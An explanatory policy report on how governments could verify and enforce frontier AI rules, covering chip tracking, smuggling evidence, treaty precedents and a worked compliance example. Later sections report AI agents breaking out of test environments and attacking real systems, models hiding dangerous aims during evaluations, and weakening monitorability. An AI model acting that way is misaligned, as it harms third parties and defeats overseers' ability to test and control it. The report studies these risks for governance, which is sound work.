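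The last goal is to certify evaluations, so that one country can trust another's safety tests. A trusted execution environment could confirm that the tested model was the one in use, but MIRI notes that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. An agreement to halt large training runs would be stricter than one that allowed training if a model passed safety tests, but it would be easier to verify because it would not need certified evaluations.

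### Looking for hidden chips

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner and location from the factory until the chip is destroyed. Inspectors could visit a random sample of sites and ask to see particular chips. The registry would be most useful for new chips, because governments would have to reconstruct the history of older ones from sales records, and the owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to help.

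Location checks could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 600 km away, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. However, someone who extracted the chip's private key could put it in another device near Singapore, and MIRI warns that current chips wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker from doing this.

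Electricity use can point to unregistered sites. Even before cooling, the 20,000 H100s in the example above would draw roughly as much power as 20,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. But factories also use a lot of power and give off heat, so these signs are mainly useful for deciding where to inspect. Baker and colleagues list power records, satellite images and financial audits as supplements because a careful cheater could defeat each one, for example by building inside an existing factory or underground.

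Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can reveal violations even when the site isn't visible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But a state may not want to reveal how it obtained such evidence, and other states may suspect that it made the evidence up.

### How much smugglers have hidden

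Chip smuggling is a real test of how well outsiders can track computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. The US think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

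Researchers found much of the evidence in public records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz of Epoch AI compared customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. Outsiders can also estimate China's total computing power. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts worked separately, one adding up the supply of chips and the other estimating demand. They arrived at 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though they accept that their errors may have cancelled out.

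These methods work much better for totals than for individual sites. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 65 times the 20,000 in the example. Enforcement has also caught only a small part of the trade. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026), which is less than 0.4% of the gap in the customs figures.

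Even an audit by the manufacturer can be inconclusive. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's search for at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had imported. Nvidia at first found about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it hasn't published a new count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It rented chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally legal, and a registry of chip locations wouldn't have revealed the rentals.

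False serial numbers can also fool inspectors. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cites a 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. It found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Inspectors would be harder to fool if they had each chip sign a random number.

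By December 2026, even Nvidia acknowledged that smuggling was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Asked about smuggling at the hearing, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

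The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering, would require that within a year of its passage, exported advanced chips have some means of detecting illegal diversion. In an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), co-sponsor Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement the measures, although their industry association had called the measures "potentially infeasible". Nvidia hasn't publicly confirmed this.

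The bill would accept site inspections, written assurances from companies or location signals, so it might not produce much new technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" audits, not random ones, and Allen's example shows why advance notice matters. In November the bill was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed them by early December.

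Under an AI agreement, unlike under export controls, the inspected country would have agreed to help, which would make registries and site visits much easier. But a cheating government would have far more money and technical skill than a smuggling ring, and could order its customs service and power companies to falsify their records.

### Lessons from weapons treaties

| Treaty system | How it checks compliance | What could carry over to AI | What differs |
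|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, and use cameras and seals | Counting chips, and checking buildings for hidden rooms during construction | A bomb's need for nuclear material doesn't shrink every year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors visit declared sites, and members can demand a search elsewhere | Inspecting private industry while protecting its secrets | Chemicals can leave traces for inspectors to sample; a deleted model may leave none |
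| Biological Weapons Convention | It has no verification system | Very little | Frontier training needs much larger and more visible facilities than biology does |

Nuclear safeguards are the closest model, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from few places. The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material for years without detecting an undeclared weapons programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

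The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The host can cover sensitive equipment and limit where inspectors go. A similar arrangement would suit data centres. However, no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another state is politically risky. Routine or random visits would not require an accusation. Syria's case also shows the limits of declarations. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining in 2013, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

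The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is a strong reason to doubt the whistleblower calculation above, because people living under the same threats don't decide independently whether to speak. Negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. AI companies and armed forces are likely to make the same objections.

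### When less computing is enough

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure doesn't change much. The computing needed for a dangerous AI model, however, keeps falling as algorithms improve. If that requirement halved every year, a project that needed 20,000 H100s in 2026 would need only 1,250 in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, which means it grows about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the share of the world's computing that a cheater had to hide would fall fivefold every year.

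Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could block a given ability forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production and large experiments with new algorithms, but this would hold back useful AI.

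Distributed training makes verification harder. As MIRI points out, monitoring large data centres encourages cheaters to use many small ones. Tracking individual chips would still work, and whistleblower programmes might too, because running dozens of sites takes more people than running one. But if developers could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary home computers, checks on specialised AI chips would not detect the training.

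The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only months, so a country that carefully controlled its leading laboratories might delay a dangerous ability very little. But developers of open models also need large clusters to train them, so an agreement that covered their countries could slow them too. It could also ban the release of weights above a certain level. Inspectors would easily notice a public release, but they couldn't recall the copies. They also couldn't do much about models that are already public, since people can adapt and run them on a small number of chips. Baker and colleagues exclude such small-scale use from their plan and admit that it may still be dangerous.

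### Secrets and enforcement

An inspector who can see a model's weights can steal them, and the location of a military data centre could help an enemy attack it. Sealed computers that release only a verdict on compliance would protect the weights. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI hardware away from other secret equipment and studying the use of data centres in movable containers by armed forces. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some exposure when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, as Baker and colleagues note. But neither had to let the other's computers process its most valuable secrets, and nobody has yet built a neutral data centre secure enough for that.

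Even perfect detection wouldn't stop a state that is willing to be caught. The IAEA reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto action. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, a decade after inspectors found problems with its declaration, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Nuclear experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to. For AI, it could be very short. A state that expelled inspectors from a lawful data centre with 500,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Sanctions usually take longer than that to have much effect.

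Baker and colleagues suggest that states agree on a series of responses, from requests for clarification and closer inspections to temporary shutdowns of suspect clusters and partial penalties. For serious violations, other parties could cut off chip exports, withdraw shared benefits or stop complying themselves. These threats would work best against countries that import their chips. Chips that need several parties' signatures could stop a violation more quickly, unless the violator had kept enough chips without locks. In that case, the parties could limit the size of lawful data centres to lengthen the breakout time, but this would also leave less computing power for everything else.

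## How would each approach enforce the same rule?

Suppose a country adopts a rule with three clauses:

1. Developers must declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The training data for such a run must exclude detailed methods for making certain viruses more dangerous.
3. The finished model must pass a dangerous-capability test before release.

An invented company, Alder, plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

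6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

All three clauses therefore apply. The test consists of 500 secret questions about biological weapons, and the model passes if it gives useful answers to fewer than 5% of them.

Under a licensing law, Alder needs a government authority's permission before training and again before release. Under a standards law, it must obey the rule and hire an approved auditor, but it doesn't have to wait for permission. With verifiable commitments, it makes the same promises to the national regulator, a nonprofit evaluator and a foreign safety institute. It also agrees not to release the model until two of the three have checked the evidence and signed.

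| | Government licence | Standards law with audits | Verifiable commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alder submits | A training plan, then its compute figures, data and finished model | A declaration of the run and a safety report, with fuller records for the auditor | Cryptographic commitments to its data and weights, then proofs or signed hardware records |
| Who sees it | The authority's staff | The auditor sees the records, and the public sees a summary | The three bodies see the results of the checks, but not the data or weights |
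| Who can say no | The authority, at either stage | Nobody in advance; a regulator or court can act later | Any two of the three bodies, by refusing to sign |
| How long Alder waits | Probably weeks or months at each stage | Only as long as its own test takes | Days for the test, plus time to settle any dispute |
| What happens on failure | Alder may not train or release the model, but can appeal | Alder faces a fine or an order to change the model | Alder breaks its promise if it releases the model, and locked chips could prevent the release |

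The estimate for licences reflects American reviews in 2026, which took 12 to 18 days, and China's filing system, which usually takes months.

### Declaring the run

Once Alder has declared its run, officials know where to look, but they would have a harder time finding a company that trained above the limit and declared nothing. A licensing authority or regulator would start that search with cloud bills, electricity use and tips from employees.

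With verifiable commitments, the chips would supply much of the evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that issue a signed "receipt" for each piece of work. A company could combine its receipts to show that no run passed 10²⁶ FLOP and that the receipts account for all its computing capacity, without revealing the details of any run. But every owner of a large cluster would have to do this, even one that used it only for weather simulation.

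The rule also has a loophole that none of the three approaches would close. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model below the threshold. Alder could declare the teacher and then release the smaller model without a test. A licensing authority with broad powers might object anyway, but chips that enforced the rule as written would allow the release. Lawmakers would have to extend the test to models trained with a declared one. Brundage and colleagues don't think the choice of threshold matters much to their auditing proposal, provided lawmakers can change it later.

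### Keeping out the hazardous data

Forty trillion tokens is roughly 160 terabytes of text, too much for anyone to read. Every approach therefore depends on a program that searches for forbidden material. A licensing authority could run its own filter on Alder's data and question employees about suspicious sources. An auditor could do the same, perhaps on a sample. With verifiable commitments, Alder would commit to the data before training and later prove that an agreed filter had flagged nothing, without showing anyone the data.

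Suppose the raw data contains 10,000 forbidden documents and the filter recognises 99% of them. The other 100 stay in, and Alder can still produce a valid proof. If somebody writes a better filter a year later, the commitment helps because Alder can't swap in cleaner data before the new search, but Alder must have kept the original data.

Petrie and colleagues mention the simpler check of confirming that all the data came from collections someone has already audited. This would work for public web text but would bar Alder from using new private data until an auditor had examined it.

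Privacy rules could limit these checks. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) argues that chips used for enforcement should collect only a few facts, such as whether a run passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. Under that limit, chips could help enforce the first clause, but the second would need a separate audit.

### Passing the test

All three approaches can use the same test, but they differ in who runs it and who decides what the result means. Under the licensing law, government testers report to the authority, which decides whether Alder may release the model. Under the standards law, Alder decides that the model has passed, and the auditor and regulator may later disagree. With verifiable commitments, the test runs inside a trusted execution environment that hides the questions from Alder and the weights from the testers.

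The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much time and money this secrecy requires. Running on ordinary processors, it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version of the same model on a graphics chip. If the 500 answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, the test would take about three days instead of 41 minutes and cost about $29 instead of 60 cents. That is little money, but the model had only 8 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with protected execution to reduce the overhead to about five times. But in 2025 that technology didn't yet work across several chips, and a model of Alder's size would need several.

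Depending on a single tester can also cause delays. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported the incident in August and could resume most testing only around the start of October. If a licensing law had named AISI as the only tester, applicants whose models needed those tests would have had to wait. Approving several testers would reduce this risk, provided they didn't all share the same equipment.

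### Four ways the rule could fail

The three approaches differ most when somebody cheats or makes a mistake.

| Case | Government licence | Standards law with audits | Verifiable commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder reports too little compute | May catch it by inspecting training logs | May catch it in a later audit | Would probably catch it once secure chip counts or training proofs exist |
| Alder deploys a different model from the one tested | Catches it only by checking again after release | Catches it only by checking again after release | Catches it if every server attests to what it is running |
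| An official blocks a rival's model | Offers little protection except an appeal | Limits the harm, because the rival needs no permission | Prevents it if two independent bodies can approve the model without the official |
| The model passes every test and still causes harm | Doesn't prevent it, but can withdraw the licence | Doesn't prevent it, but can fine Alder or restrict the model | Doesn't prevent it, but preserves evidence of what happened |

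Alder might falsify its compute report by leaving out 10 trillion of its 40 trillion tokens, which would lower the reported total to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit. If Alder used Nvidia H100s at 40% of their top speed, the data centre's bills would show about 83 million chip-hours, while the reported run should have needed only 62.5 million. But Alder could claim that the chips had averaged 30% of their top speed, which would make the figures match. An inspector or auditor would need the detailed training logs, or an employee willing to explain them.

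If Alder had committed to only 30 trillion tokens in advance, a quarter of its training steps would use data outside the commitment. Checking 17 random steps would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Nobody can yet prove real training steps at this scale, so this advantage is theoretical.

Alder could also divide the run between several cloud companies so that no company's share exceeded the limit. Ansari compares this to splitting bank payments to avoid money-laundering checks. A licensing authority could demand records from all the companies and add them up. Chip receipts would reveal the whole run only if every company's chips issued them.

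Deploying a different model is easier, and it can happen without intent to cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers to identify the configuration behind them. They made 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names, including dated versions meant to stay fixed, had a configuration stable enough for an outsider to know which system an earlier test had covered. A licence that identified Alder's model only by name would therefore reveal little about what customers were getting.

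*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests aviation as one template for AI licensing, where the US aviation authority issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. An AI authority could similarly approve Alder's tested model and then, separately, the way Alder deploys it. Attestation from each server would provide much of the evidence for the second approval. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would be one to four years before a developer could prove that it had trained, tested and deployed the same model.

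Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss a method that needs no help from the developer. An outsider regularly sends the model the same questions and looks for changes in its answers. This would catch many ordinary updates, but if Alder knew the questions, it could train the new version to answer them as the old one did.

Now suppose the official in charge favours Alder and wants to hold up a rival, Birch, whose model has passed the test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists this among the dangers of a powerful AI regulator, which might retaliate against companies that have fallen out of political favour or use safety reports to monitor their capabilities. Under a licensing law, the official can delay the licence, and Birch may lose months of sales before a court decides. Under a standards law, the official can still open an unfair investigation, but Birch can sell its model in the meantime.

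With verifiable commitments, the evaluator and the foreign institute could approve Birch's model without the official. This protection disappears if one government controls two of the three signers. Birch could also publish its signed test result, which would make the delay harder to defend under any approach.

Petrie and colleagues point out that a rule applied automatically to every chip gives officials less room for favouritism than permission granted case by case. They also want authorities to be able to prove how they have used their power. A signed permission would show that Alder had been allowed to run its chips, but it would be much harder to prove that the authority had given no secret permissions to anyone else.

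### Why a valid proof can't show that a model is safe

Alder might follow the rule and still release a dangerous model. A proof that the model scored 3% on the test wouldn't show that the test covered every danger. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), performance on a finite set of tests can't guarantee how a model will behave across the endless variety of situations it meets in use.

The problem is worse if a model conceals something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain that a model which hides an aim during testing can produce the same answers as a model without that aim. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden dangerous aim and always behaves well in tests, while 95% of the others pass. After a pass, the chance that the model has the hidden aim is:

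0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05%

In this example, passing the test slightly raises the probability that the model is deceptive, because a deceptive model never fails. A zero-knowledge proof of the result wouldn't change that probability. Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests often work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a known ability or treats groups of people differently.

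Examining a model's internal calculations could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors trained on these calculations caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. That is promising, but if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the detectors would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case, and people would have to investigate them. Running the detectors also requires access to the weights, which few outside auditors have. Seth and Sankarapu don't think the technique is mature enough to settle the question on its own.

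Some harm depends on what people do with a model's answers. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws. A chip performs the same calculation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. An official or auditor could consider who the customer is and what they intend, but doing so requires judgement and may intrude on the customer's privacy.

The rule's third clause also applies too late to prevent harm during development. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development. A better rule would require some tests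 before Alder's own staff could give the model access to the internet or to important systems.

Even then, monitoring would still be needed, because no test is complete. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported AISI's latest findings in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on 2 December. They call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable. In AISI's tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

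These findings matter for all three approaches. A licensing authority might approve a model on condition that Alder monitors it, an auditor might check that the monitors are switched on, and a server might attest that they are. None of this would help much if the monitors could no longer recognise dangerous behaviour. AISI's findings come from testing models directly, so they are good evidence of a general trend, but they don't show how often a particular model will cause harm in use.

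### How the approaches compare

| | Government licence | Standards law with audits | Verifiable commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Companies within one government's reach; can cover training, internal use and release | Companies that operate or sell in the jurisdiction, usually above a compute or revenue threshold | Declared computing in any country that takes part; misses hidden data centres |
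| Readiness | Could start with inspectors and company records, but lacks trusted tests for the worst risks | In force in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 | Signed records are available now; secure chip counts and proofs of full training runs are years away |
| Cost | Many expert officials, and lost sales while companies wait | Fairly low for developers, but regulators need skilled staff | An estimated 2 to 10% extra for training proofs, plus new hardware for other methods |
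| Secrecy | Officials may need the weights and training data | Auditors see internal records, and the public may get a heavily redacted report | Can hide the data and weights from the verifiers |
| Speed | Weeks to months | No official wait before release | Fast for automatic checks, slower for safety tests and disputes |
| Legal force | Release without permission is an offence | Fines and orders after a breach | Needs a law, a contract or locked chips behind it |
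| Resistance to abuse of power | Weak without published criteria, deadlines and appeals | Better, because officials can't block a model merely by delaying | Potentially strong with independent signers, but very weak if one body holds the keys |
| Main failure | Officials approve a dangerous model or block a safe one for bad reasons | A company complies on paper and nobody notices the danger | A valid proof answers the wrong question, or the work happens on undeclared chips |

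The table compares pure versions of each approach, and a government could combine their strengths.

### Licence conditions met by proof

A licensing authority could accept proofs for the parts of the rule that a computer can check, and leave the safety test to people. Alder would prove that its declared run used the permitted data, and the authority would spend its time testing what the model can do. Fewer officials would then have access to Alder's secrets.

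Petrie and colleagues suggest building the decision into the hardware, so that very large training runs would need a chip authorisation. The authority would issue it only to developers that had passed an audit, and renew it only while they followed the rules. Belfield (2025) proposes a simpler incentive in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers could obtain the newest chips only if they accepted oversight. This would require much less new technology but give the authority less control over chips developers had already bought.

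Both proposals would discourage false declarations. They would also give more power to an official who wanted to block a rival, because Birch would need permission to use its chips as well as to release its model. Ansari adds that governments shouldn't pass rules that depend on hardware nobody has built yet, because they couldn't enforce them. A law could avoid this by accepting inspections and company records at first, and proofs once they work.

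### Audits backed by signed records

Signed audit records need much less new technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system for government agencies that use AI to score grant applications. The agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, instructions and scoring rules, and puts it in a public log. An independent verifier then compares each server's attestation with the list.

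Alder's auditor could log its signed test result in the same way. If the log also contained the pass mark, officials couldn't secretly change the mark after seeing Birch's score.

A careless auditor can still sign a bad report, so somebody has to supervise the auditors. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that only a government can approve oversight organisations and withdraw that approval. Signed records would at least let the government check what evidence an auditor had when it passed a model that later caused harm.

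### Release decisions that need a quorum

A law could also require two of three bodies to approve Alder's model before release. The bodies that approve could sign an ordinary document, and a court could punish Alder for releasing the model without two signatures. Unlike joint control of training, this doesn't need special chips.

This would protect Birch from a single hostile official, but a government may not want a foreign institute to decide whether a domestic company can sell its product. It could choose a domestic court-appointed panel or a second national agency instead, though either would be less independent. All three bodies might also miss the same danger if they relied on the same 500 questions. They would be more likely to catch it if each ran different tests and one examined the model's inner workings.

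Release and emergency suspension could have different quorums. For example, any one body could suspend a released model for 14 days, and the suspension would then end unless a second body agreed to extend it. This would let a body that discovered a serious danger act at once. An official who wanted to harm Birch could also use this power, but only for two weeks, and the law could forbid the same body from suspending the model again without new evidence.
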